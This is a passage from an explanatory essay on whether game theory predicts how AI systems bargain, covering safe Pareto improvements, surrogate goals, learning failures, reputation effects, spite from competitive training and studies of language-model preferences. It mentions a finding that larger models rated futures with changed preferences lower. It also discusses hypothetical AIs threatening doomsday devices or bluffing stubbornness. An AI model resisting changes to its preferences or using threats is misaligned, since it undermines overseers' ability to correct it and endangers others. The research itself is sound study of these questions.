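Safe Pareto improvements apply a similar idea to whatever strategies the agents already have. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced them for people who send delegates to negotiate and can't assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. In that setting, the improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé asked whether agents that maximise expected utility would each choose such a change for themselves. Their agents submit programs that can read each other, as in the scheduling example. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called the default. If the other side's program also renegotiates, each works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they play that instead. Otherwise they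 stick to the defaults.

In an example from DiGiovanni, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If they can renegotiate, both still make the same demands, but when the demands clash, they agree to fight for control without the device. The fight may still be terrible, but both prefer it to doomsday, and neither has conceded anything in the negotiation.

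But there may be many possible improvements, and the agents may disagree about which to use. In the scheduling example, each assistant could propose its own favourite slot as the compromise, and they would then have the same dispute again.

DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept after a clash. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an efficient outcome from the overlap by a fixed rule. In the demand game, the relevant outcomes are these:

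- A adds outcomes in which B gets exactly 40 and A gets anything from 40 to 60.
- B adds outcomes in which A gets exactly 40 and B gets anything from 40 to 60.

These two sets share one outcome, 40 for each. If both agents have demanded 60, they now get 40 each instead of nothing.

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the lowest payoff an agent gets in any efficient outcome its Pareto meet minimum. In the demand game this is 40, which an agent gets when it gives way completely. They show that, under their assumptions, agents who make this change always get at least their Pareto meet minimum.

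The floor is well above the payoff from fighting when conflict is catastrophic, but may be useless when it isn't. In the running example, each side gets 0 if the other gets everything, so the floor is at most 0 for each. Fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so the theorem guarantees them nothing better than fighting. But if fighting reduced each side's payoff by 80 instead of 10, it would be worth −20 to A and −40 to B, and the theorem would guarantee each of them at least 0.

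Each agent should be willing to add these outcomes because they don't reward its opponent for refusing to give way. Suppose A has demanded 60. B could have had 40 by giving way, and B would also get exactly 40 from the outcomes A adds. A can still hold out for an outcome in which it gets 60, so it seems to risk nothing by adding the others.

This argument works only if adding the outcomes doesn't make B behave worse towards A. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents are certain it won't. They also assume that programs without renegotiation treat a renegotiating program just as they would treat its default. When two programs have the same expected payoff, each agent must prefer the one that accepts more outcomes. Finally, the rule for choosing from the overlap must not make anyone worse off when the overlap gains options that are at least as good for everyone as the previous choice.

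*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, lists the remaining requirements more clearly. Every agent must know the payoffs and be able to see that commitments are real, for instance by reading source code. The agents must commit independently, and each must either think its choice is negligible evidence about the others' choices or ignore such evidence, as a causal decision theorist would. Two near-copies using evidential decision theory wouldn't satisfy this last condition.

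### Doubts about the floor

Macé and colleagues called the assumptions about beliefs mild because an agent that punished others for offering a fallback would seem to hurt itself. DiGiovanni is more cautious in a later research agenda. An agent may avoid examining its opponents closely, for fear that they will exploit its attention to detail. It might notice only whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder if so.

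The agenda also reports a flaw in the published program, which offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the right kind of renegotiation program, even one that has become more aggressive because the fallback exists. Offering the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder in response seems like a simple repair, but DiGiovanni says someone still needs to check it formally.

The demand game shows why such conditions matter. Without a fallback, demanding 60 is a gamble, because both agents get nothing if they both do it. With a fallback of 40 each, an agent that demands 60 gets 60 if the other demands 40, and 40 if the other demands 60, so it never does worse than by demanding 40. Both agents now have reason to demand 60, and they will end up with 40 each and 20 left over. This is much better than nothing, but if A would otherwise have demanded 40 and let B have 60, B gets 20 less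 because the fallback led A to demand more.

DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that B might impose. The first is that A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part in the scheme. The second is that A makes the demand it would have made if it had known that B wouldn't take part. If A has already decided to demand 60 because it expects a fallback, it meets the first condition, since its demand no longer depends on what B does. It fails the second if it would have demanded 40 without that expectation. The agents in the 2024 model choose independently, so the first condition holds automatically, and it is enough when combined with the assumptions about beliefs. It is an open question whether agents outside the model would insist on the second.

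Verification is also a problem, because B may need to check how A's program would have responded to programs that nobody submitted, which is harder than checking what it did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the fact. A could also hand all its bargaining to an AI with a surrogate goal, in which case B might need to check only the goal.

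For example, A's AI could treat a threat to run a harmless computer simulation just as seriously as a threat against A itself. If the harmless threat is slightly easier for B to carry out, B prefers to make that one, because A's AI is equally likely to give in to either. If the AI refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses nothing it originally cared about.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the agents can't guarantee a higher floor even if all the assumptions hold. The agents may fail to reach an efficient deal even if they renegotiate many times and must improve the outcome for both in every round, because each may believe that the other will accept almost anything in the last round. Each then offers the smallest possible improvement in every round, and they finish barely above where they began. In the demand game, this could leave them with little more than 40 each, wasting nearly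 a fifth of the prize.

### Bargaining without the equilibrium assumption

DiGiovanni's later work goes further and does not start by assuming ideal bargainers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* follows two AI agents, Alice and Bob, before and after the first moment when each knows which program the other has committed to. After that moment, the programs exchange demands and plans for what to do if talks fail, then either divide the resource or lock in incompatible demands.

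Most of the strategic choices come earlier. Alice can bind herself in stages, for example by promising never to accept less than half, or by handing later decisions to a successor with a particular decision theory. She can spend time thinking or developing better ways to make commitments. She can also open or close the channels through which she would learn about Bob's commitments.

It can be rational for a bargainer to block news of the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to commit to a sophisticated program but can't yet do so credibly. Bob might use the delay to lock in a high demand, hoping that she will hear of it and give way. He has less reason to do this if he knows that she can't hear of it. But Bob may block news of Alice's commitments for the same reason, and both may then commit without knowing what the other has done.

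The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two agents, Alice and Bob, interact. It leaves out the choices of human developers, such as whether to train their AIs to be cooperative. It doesn't assume that Alice and Bob maximise expected utility, have accurate beliefs about each other, use any particular decision theory, or play a Nash equilibrium. They can commit at different times, and their abilities can change.

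The model makes too few assumptions to predict a specific outcome such as "A gets 60". It has no theorems so far, and for now it is used to identify decisions that could matter in a negotiation. DiGiovanni regards dropping the equilibrium assumption as one of the most important starting points for a good theory of AI bargaining. The strategy is to change the theory to cover more kinds of agent, rather than wait for AI agents to fit the standard theory.

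### Predictions, possibilities and guarantees

Few of these results are point predictions. Rubinstein's model predicts that A gets about 60 when the risk of breakdown is small, and the model with a fixed order of commitment predicts almost 70 if A goes first. Both predictions require exact knowledge of how the negotiation works and agents that correctly foresee each other's responses. Smarter agents might have that foresight, but we would still need to know which of the two negotiations they are in.

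The theorems about conditional promises and conditional disclosure show that an efficient equilibrium exists if agents have certain abilities. Usually many other equilibria exist as well, so predicting peace from these theorems requires the further assumption that the agents will find the same good equilibrium. The demand game shows that rationality alone doesn't justify this assumption.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's ceiling of 84 per cent applies to every possible procedure, but only when the agents are willing to misstate their values for profit. A buyer and seller who always reported their true values would make every worthwhile trade and collect the full 1/6. AI systems with a strong habit of honesty could therefore beat the ceiling for ideal bargainers, at least when bargaining with each other. The ceiling describes AI systems better as they grow more capable only if they also become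 more willing to misstate their values for profit, so the convergence argument would have to show that they do.

Safe Pareto improvements come closest to a guarantee that holds for many kinds of agent. If A and B keep their original demands but replace a doomsday device with an ordinary fight, both are better off by their own standards, whether those demands came from careful calculation or a bad habit. This is true however rational they are. Whether they would choose the change themselves does depend on their rationality, and the 2024 theorem covers only agents with suitable beliefs about each other.

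So the third premise is at best half right. An ideal bargainer fits the theory's description, but in the demand game that description allows a good deal for A, a good deal for B, or nothing for either. The result depends on what each bargainer expects of the other, which norm of fairness it has adopted, and when it can commit. Two equally rational AI systems may differ in all three because their developers trained them differently.

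## Whether agents close to the ideal behave as the theory predicts

The fourth premise of the convergence argument is that an agent close to the ideal behaves almost as an ideal agent would. An earlier example gave one reason to doubt this, since a two-point error about B's costs led A to risk a war that an ideal A would have avoided. A more capable agent should make fewer such errors, but economists have also found cases where better reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Two excellent reasoners may be unable to predict each other, and two rational parties who each slightly doubt that the other is rational may behave quite differently than they would without that doubt.

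### Learning to predict an equal

Bargaining theory usually assumes that each party correctly foresees the other's strategy. One defence is that parties who deal with each other often enough will learn to. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, and updates them correctly as it watches the other play. If those beliefs give the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small (a condition economists call a "grain of truth"), each player will eventually predict the course of play accurately, and play will come to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

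*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to these beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's real strategy is one that the other considered possible. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider possible, and the guarantee no longer holds.

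Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs meet a condition he called neutrality, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not choose. Neutrality means roughly that the list of strategies the players consider possible was not chosen to favour an equilibrium. For example, the list treats both players alike, and if it contains a strategy, it also contains the same strategy with two actions swapped.

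Nachbar's 1996 working paper gives an example using repeated matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. Each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a coin every round. A good reply for A is to copy B's first move in every later round, and a good reply for B is to show the opposite of A's first move in every later round. Neither reply is among the strategies the players expect from each other. If both open with heads, A keeps showing heads and B switches to tails, so A loses every round after the first. A has now seen B show both sides, which rules out both constant strategies, so it concludes that B is tossing a coin. However often it loses, A still expects to win half the remaining rounds and sees no reason to change.

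Nachbar found that having the players consider a longer list of strategies doesn't solve this problem as long as the list stays neutral, because the best reply to a list of more complicated strategies is itself more complicated. The list can include the best reply only if it has so many strategies that the players can no longer learn which one they are facing.

This is why the gap need not close when capability rises on both sides. If each generation of AI systems can model every opponent that the previous generation could have built, a system needs a strategy more complicated than any it can model to make full use of that ability. Its opponent from the same generation does too, so neither can model the other. An agent can predict an opponent that is far behind it, but on Goldstein's account, bargaining models apply to humans and AI systems mainly when their power is comparable.

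The theorem also covers the repeated Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to agree but prefer different agreements. This game is much closer to bargaining than matching pennies. Nachbar claimed only that one can't rule out a failure of prediction, not that failure is likely. He also noted that players who kept missing each other in a coordination game might find a way to talk. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal to play, not every strategy on the list. Under that weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

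*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reached a negative result without restricting the players' beliefs. In its example, two people play matching pennies every day for snacks, and neither knows how much the other likes the snacks. If A predicts that B will show tails, A will show tails too. But if B is good at predicting A, B will foresee this and show heads, so A's prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises and the other knows the probabilities.

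A rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, the two are worth the same to B only if its tastes in snacks satisfy an exact equation. B can have made only a finite number of different predictions by any given day, while its tastes can vary continuously, so the probability that its tastes satisfy any of the matching equations is zero. So in every round at least one player predicts badly.

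This simple argument assumes that players ignore the future. Foster and Young extended it to patient players in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. If small random amounts change the payoffs and each player knows only its own payoffs, then whatever method the players use to learn from each other's actions, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles near an equilibrium.

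Most bargaining isn't like this, because both sides can gain from a deal. A second result covers any finite game, but it allows the random changes in payoffs to be large enough to sometimes turn the game into something like matching pennies. It also shows only that failure has a positive probability. Still, disputes often include contests like matching pennies, over when to bluff or where to attack.

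Even when players can't predict each other, an outside observer may also be able to predict their average behavior. If each player in matching pennies expects the other to keep showing heads as often as before, and chooses the best reply, both will show heads about half the time in the long run, as in equilibrium. Such averages could be enough for a researcher forecasting thousands of small disputes between AI systems, but they are much less useful for forecasting a single war.

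### An oracle that restores prediction

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies with a grain of truth by giving the players an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A player can ask the oracle whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The program may itself consult the oracle, so players can use the oracle to reason about other players who are using it to reason about them.

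This could create a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. It therefore gives each answer with probability 1/2, which makes the program output 1 with probability 1/2. This is allowed because a reflective oracle may give either answer when the true probability is exactly the threshold p, which is 1/2 here.

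With this device, the set of available strategies includes every strategy that a computer could follow and the best replies to beliefs about strategies in the set. The device also avoids Foster and Young's obstacle, because the oracle can make heads and tails worth exactly the same to a player, and the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues, reported that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied a proof. It also showed that players who have the oracle and know which repeated game they are playing will come arbitrarily close to playing an equilibrium.

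No program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one by revising its answers forever. The answers eventually get arbitrarily close to the right ones, but nobody can tell when that has happened. Leike and colleagues called their solution "purely theoretical" but hoped it might lead to practical methods.

The players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as selecting one consistent set of mutual beliefs that every player knows, so it does some of the coordinating that two rival AI systems would have to do themselves. Two copies of one model might achieve something similar by running the same approximation of the oracle, but systems from competing companies could run different approximations, or stop at different points, and get different answers.

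Even with an oracle, players can fail to learn if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe players with dogmatic beliefs, each convinced that if it changes how it plays, it will probably never get anything again. In matching pennies, one such player might repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the other always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds. The second could do better by changing its play, but its belief keeps it from trying.

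The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. These agents explore enough to approach an equilibrium even in an unknown game. But exploring can include starting a conflict. The theorem guarantees only that an agent will eventually do nearly as well as possible given what has already happened, so it can still hold for an agent that starts a ruinous war and then does nearly as well as the damage allows.

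### A slight doubt about the other side

Two ideal agents may still depart from the theory's predictions if they aren't sure that the other is ideal. The classic case is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Both should defect in the last round, since nothing comes after it. They should then defect in the round before, because nothing they do there will change the last round, and so on back to the start. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 when only one defects), two players who defect for 100 rounds get 100 points each, when they could have had 300 each by cooperating.

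Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that this can change if a player is slightly unsure what kind of opponent it has. Let A give a 1 per cent chance to B being a simple program that plays tit-for-tat, and assume for the moment that a rational B would defect throughout. Here is what A can expect over 100 rounds:

| A's plan | Against a rational B | Against the program | Average |
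|---|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | 100 | 104 | 100.04 |
| Cooperate until B defects, and defect in the last round anyway | 99 | 302 | 101.03 |

A loses only 1 point by cooperating if B turns out to be rational, so A cooperates. But then a rational B shouldn't defect at the start, because it can do much better by pretending to be the program. Defecting from start to finish is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even if both players are perfectly rational. In a game of N rounds, this happens whenever A thinks the chance of facing the program is greater than 1 in 2N − 1, so the longer the game, the less doubt is needed. Two rational players can then cooperate for most of a long game and defect only near the end.

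Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model on people and reported that it seemed to predict their behaviour well. So the theory can describe imperfect agents, but only after someone has changed its assumption about what they believe. The original prediction was also too pessimistic, and a little doubt made both players better off. (An AI system that cooperated even in the last round would need some other explanation.)

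Doubt about the length of the game has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. The result extends to any repeated game, where each feasible outcome that gives every player at least what it could secure on its own then has an equilibrium close to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theory therefore allows almost all of these outcomes instead of predicting exactly one.

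### One stubborn demand

A slight doubt about whether the other party is rational can also make both parties worse off. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), two parties divide a prize worth 1, and each may be a stubborn type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. If the parties can make offers in quick succession, one that reveals it is rational ends up conceding almost at once. So rational parties pretend to be stubborn, and each waits for the other to give in.

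Suppose the only stubborn type on either side demands 0.6, both parties are equally likely to be stubborn, and each week of delay reduces the value of a deal to each of them by 1 per cent. A party that concedes now gets 0.4. If it waits a week, it loses about 0.004 through delay but gains 0.2 if the other side concedes in the meantime. It is indifferent between conceding and waiting only if the other side concedes with a probability of 0.004/0.2, or 2 per cent, per week. In equilibrium, each party therefore expects the other to concede at random at that rate.

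Every week without a concession makes it more likely that a party holding out is really stubborn. The two parties are equal, so their reputations grow at the same speed, and neither has to give way at the start. A rational party then expects 0.4 whether it waits or concedes immediately. Two rational parties together expect 0.8 and lose the other fifth to delay. If stubborn types are very rare, the average wait is about 25 weeks.

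Making the stubborn type rarer doesn't reduce this loss. If its probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, a rational party may pretend to be stubborn for as long as 691 weeks instead of 230, but its expected payoff is still 0.4. If the probability is exactly zero and both parties know it, Rubinstein's model applies, and they split the prize evenly at once, getting 0.5 each. In this example, two AI systems that behaved ideally in all but one case in a million would still waste a fifth of the prize on average.

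The example depends on the parties being evenly matched. Suppose B is ten times less likely than A to be stubborn. To keep A's reputation for stubbornness from getting ahead of its own, a rational B gives in at the start often enough that A gets an immediate concession with probability 0.9. A then expects 0.58 and B expects 0.4, so together they lose only 0.02. This is true whether the probabilities of being stubborn are one in a hundred for A and one in a thousand for B, or one in a million and one in ten million. The outcome depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which may both be too small to measure.

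### Many possible demands

Abreu and Gul themselves were much more favourable. They proved that when many kinds of stubborn agent are possible, delay and waste vanish as stubborn agents become rare. Each party's share is then inversely proportional to its rate of impatience. Two equally patient parties get half each, and if B is twice as impatient as A, A gets two-thirds. Rubinstein's model gives the same shares when offers follow each other quickly, so in this case agents close to the ideal behave almost as ideal agents would.

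The reason is that a modest demand is easier to defend. Suppose A still demands 0.6, but B pretends to be a type that demands 0.55. B now loses less by waiting for a concession than by giving A its 0.6, and both sides stay willing to wait if A concedes at a rate of about 2.7 per cent per week and B at 3 per cent. As long as neither concedes, B therefore builds a reputation for stubbornness faster than A does. To make up the difference, A has to concede at the start with some probability, which is about 78 per cent if each party's demand leaves a one-in-a-million chance that it is really stubborn. That probability rises towards 100 per cent as stubborn types become rarer. B expects about 0.52 from demanding 0.55, compared with 0.4 from demanding 0.6. A has the same reason to ask for less, so the two demands move towards an even split.

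So whether a small departure matters depends on what other departures the parties consider possible. If an AI system could be stubborn about almost any share, the favourable result applies. But developers might train many systems from a few models with the same built-in bottom line, and then the case with a single stubborn demand could be more realistic.

In *Bargaining and reputation: an experiment on bargaining in the presence of behavioural types*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer had people play the Abreu–Gul model in a laboratory. Their subjects imitated the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced, as the theory predicts. This supports the mechanism in human bargainers, though the data matched the theory only qualitatively.

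### Whether selection removes stubborn agents

Developers and customers might weed out stubborn systems, as defenders of the first premise expect them to weed out other exploitable traits. *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, 2003) examines a similar question using evolutionary stability, a test from biology for whether a population's mix of types can persist when newcomers of other types arrive.

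The case with a single demand of 0.6 shows why selection might leave some stubborn agents in place. A rational agent has an expected payoff of 0.4. A stubborn agent acts the same way except that it never gives in at the end, which lowers its payoff only when its opponent is stubborn too. If z is the proportion of stubborn agents, a stubborn agent's expected payoff is 0.4 × (1 − z^1.5). When 1 per cent of agents are stubborn, that is only 0.0004 less than a rational agent's.

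Real agents use up resources when they reason. If working out a strategy uses up 0.0004 of the prize for a rational agent, rational and stubborn agents do equally well when 1 per cent of agents are stubborn. Stubborn agents do better and become more common when their share is below that level, and they become less common when it is above. Even a tiny deduction for reasoning therefore keeps a few stubborn agents in the population, and in this example those few make everyone else lose a fifth of the prize. Stubborn agents would be rarer if reasoning used up fewer resources, but everyone else would still lose a fifth of the prize as long as some remained.

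Selection can also be slow. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which more successful players became more common. Exploitation eventually wiped out cooperation, as the theory of ideal players predicts, but the populations could first seem to settle at partial cooperation for a long time. A theory that describes where selection ends up may be a poor guide to AI systems that developers replace every few months.

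### When others can see what an agent wants

Selection can act on preferences as well as on the fixed rules of behaviour considered so far. Economists who study the evolution of preferences assume that agents maximise whatever utility function they have, but that the agents with the highest material payoffs become more common. In an earlier example, B made itself spiteful on purpose to get a better deal, but selection can spread spite without any agent planning it.

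In a hypothetical population of equally strong agents who meet in pairs to divide prizes of 100, a fight is worth 40 to an ordinary agent and 55 to a spiteful one. Two ordinary agents agree on 50 each. If everyone can see who is spiteful, the Nash solution gives a spiteful agent 57.5 against an ordinary one. Two spiteful agents can't both get 55, so they fight, and each ends up with 40 in material terms.

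While spite is rare, spiteful agents average 57.5 and the others 50, so spite spreads. It stops spreading when three-quarters of the agents are spiteful. At that point both kinds average about 44, and more than half of all meetings end in a fight. Every agent in this population maximises expected utility without error, yet on average they are all worse off than if none of them had been spiteful.

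The result is the opposite if nobody can see who is spiteful. An ordinary agent offers a spiteful one 50, as it would offer anyone. The spiteful agent refuses, fights, and gets 40, so a few spiteful agents in an ordinary population would do badly and disappear. This complicates the hope that AI systems will avoid conflict by becoming transparent. If agents can read each other's goals, they can verify promises, but agents with hostile goals also do better.

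### Training agents to beat each other

Spite may also come from competitive training, as Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warned, and the running example shows how much difference it could make. Without spite, A and B both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to a fight. Now let training give each agent its own payoff minus a fraction w of the other's, and assume that the agents come to value outcomes in the same way. A then prefers a split to fighting if its share is above

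(50 + 70w)/(1 + w),

and B prefers the split if A's share is below

(70 + 50w)/(1 + w).

When w is one-half, the only splits acceptable to both agents give A between 56.7 and 63.3. When w is 1, the only split left is 60 for A and 40 for B, which neither agent prefers to a fight. Conflict-seeking preferences have removed every deal that both sides would prefer to a fight, even though the prize, the odds and the agents' reasoning are unchanged.

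The size of w depends on how developers run the competition. If they score each agent against the average of ten others, lowering its current opponent's score by 1 improves the agent's relative score by only 0.1. So w is 0.1, and most of the bargaining range remains, with A's share anywhere from 51.8 to 68.2. In a contest between two agents, w is 1. Competitive training is therefore most dangerous when each agent has few rivals.

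As Hadfield and Koh warned, a learned agent may not value outcomes exactly as its training reward scored them. It might learn to be ruthless only in games that resemble its training games, or it might acquire a general preference for beating others.

### Mistaken agents and hostile ones

An agent that turns down a good offer may be irrational, or it may be rational and want something other than the prize. Suppose B offers A 60 and A fights instead. A may have overestimated its chance of winning, it may follow a fixed rule never to take less than 65, or it may enjoy harming B. B would see the same behavior in all three cases.

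These causes have different consequences for the convergence argument. A more capable A will probably estimate its chances better, so improvement tends to remove the first cause. It doesn't remove the third, spite, because better reasoning only makes a spiteful A more effective at harming B. A spiteful expected utility maximiser already fully meets the theory's definition of an ideal bargainer, so AI systems could converge on the ideal and still fight far more often than a theorist would predict by equating their utilities with their shares. A smarter agent might drop the fixed rule, or might keep it because it gets results.

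The cause of the fight also determines what would prevent it. If A is mistaken, B can show it evidence of the real odds. If A is spiteful, B can make fighting do more damage to A, which will settle once its losses outweigh the pleasure of doing harm. If A follows a fixed rule, it would fight however much it stood to lose. Even a safe Pareto improvement, such as replacing a doomsday device with an ordinary fight, could fail with spiteful agents. Two stubborn agents would welcome the replacement, but an agent that wants its opponent to suffer may prefer the device.

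### Writing the departures into the model

A defender of the theory can reply that it covers all of these cases. Game theorists already treat an opponent of unknown character as one of several possible types, each with its own probability. They can count stubbornness as a type, just as they count having a lot to lose from fighting, and Kreps and Abreu, each with co-authors, did this. Spite needs even less adjustment, since it is only a different utility function. On this view, near-ideal agents behave as the theory predicts once we have described them correctly.

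The reply is right, but it makes the theory much less predictive. When there is one stubborn type on each side and the parties are evenly matched, rational parties lose 2α − 1 of the prize, where α is the share the stubborn type demands. They lose a fifth of the prize if it demands 0.6, and four-fifths if it demands 0.9. A theorist who is free to choose α can therefore explain almost any amount of waste after the fact. Being free to choose the utility function gives even more room, since, as Shah pointed out in discussing coherence, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

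Abreu and Gul also assume that both sides know which stubborn types are possible and how likely each is, and that each side knows that the other knows this. Two AI systems from different developers might have quite different ideas about which types the other could be. Each would then have to learn about the other by watching how it plays, which brings back the problem identified by Nachbar and by Foster and Young.

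Some of the theory's conclusions don't depend on the exact list. Rational parties have a reason to imitate stubborn ones, modest demands are easier to defend than greedy ones, and spite leaves fewer deals that both sides prefer to a fight. These conclusions would help someone design a training method or a negotiation. To predict what two particular AI systems will do, we would also need to know how often such systems refuse to move, what share they hold out for, and how much they care about each other's losses. These things depend on how developers trained the systems, so we can't derive them from the theory of ideal bargainers.

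## Measurements of consistency in language models

Researchers have to measure how stubborn or erratic AI systems are. Language models are convenient to test because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and it has no memory of its earlier answers. If the first premise of the convergence argument is right, more capable models should answer more consistently. But hardly any studies so far have covered threats, fights or rejected offers. Most have tested which of two outcomes, tasks or jokes a model prefers, where "prefers" means only that the model chooses it more often.

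### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked which outcome each model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times, and in both orders, to estimate how often each model chose each outcome.

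They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random number with mean μ and variance σ². Whichever outcome has the higher number on a given occasion wins, so the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. If these also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, one utility function describes the language model well.

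The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Circular preferences became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in less than 1 per cent of the triples of outcomes tested. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce them in a quarter of triples.

This is good evidence that the largest models have something like a ranking of outcomes. But most triples from such a list are easy to rank consistently. A model can put a fall in world poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike, without comparing any outcomes that are close in value. Bargainers mostly compare options that are close in value, such as a share of 58 and a share of 62 with conditions attached. Also, 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so a cycle rate just under 1 per cent could still leave about 200,000 cycles.

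Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. They fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared them with these averages. The gap shrank as models became more capable, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with victories by particular candidates. Nash's theory needs lotteries to be valued this way, because otherwise a fight can't be given a number to compare with a sure share. An average gap can still hide particular violations, such as a special preference for a sure $1 million.

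On one measure, more capable models fit standard bargaining theory less well. When asked to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Across models, hyperbolic curves fitted better as capability rose, and exponential curves fitted worse. Rubinstein's and Fearon's models assume exponential discounting, in which each period of delay reduces a sum's value by the same fraction. A hyperbolic discounter might instead divide a sum due in t months by 1 + 0.1t. A year ahead, it would prefer 108 in month 13 to 100 in month 12, but when month 12 arrived, it would take the 100. Such an agent could sincerely plan to hold out for a better deal and then settle early. The questions were hypothetical, and nobody has shown that models reverse themselves like this in a negotiation, but the trend is the opposite of what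 the convergence argument predicts.

Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had changed, roughly as Omohundro would have expected. Mazeika and colleagues noted that this doesn't show current models resist such changes.

### Wording, order and forced choice

Critics of the study pointed out that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" will produce a choice whether or not it has a preference, just as a person might pick one while thinking the question misguided. Many models also favour one of the two answer positions. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcomes the letters stood for.

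Mazeika and colleagues replied that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has no other way to do so. When they averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, the fitted utilities predicted the remaining choices much better. This supports their interpretation when the goal is to estimate a ranking. An opponent in a negotiation, however, presents its options once and in one order, so the position bias will not be averaged out.

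The reply also doesn't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Slightly improving one of the options, as he did with the Fabergé egg, would help distinguish them. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably took more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but a 50–50 split could indicate either indifference or a preferential gap.

The wording of the questions also affects the measured preferences. The study's most quoted result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When a critic reworded the question and reran the comparisons, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and placing the questions in long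 software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Both findings can be true, because a correlation over a wide range of outcomes depends mostly on the extremes, so a model can rank asteroid strikes last in every wording while its choices between outcomes of similar value change.

Surveys of models' cultural values raise similar doubts. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether survey answers reflect a stable property of the model, and whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations without systematic robustness checks. Predicting a model's conduct in a war from its answers about everyday items such as kayaks requires a much larger extrapolation.

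### Improving an option should not make it lose

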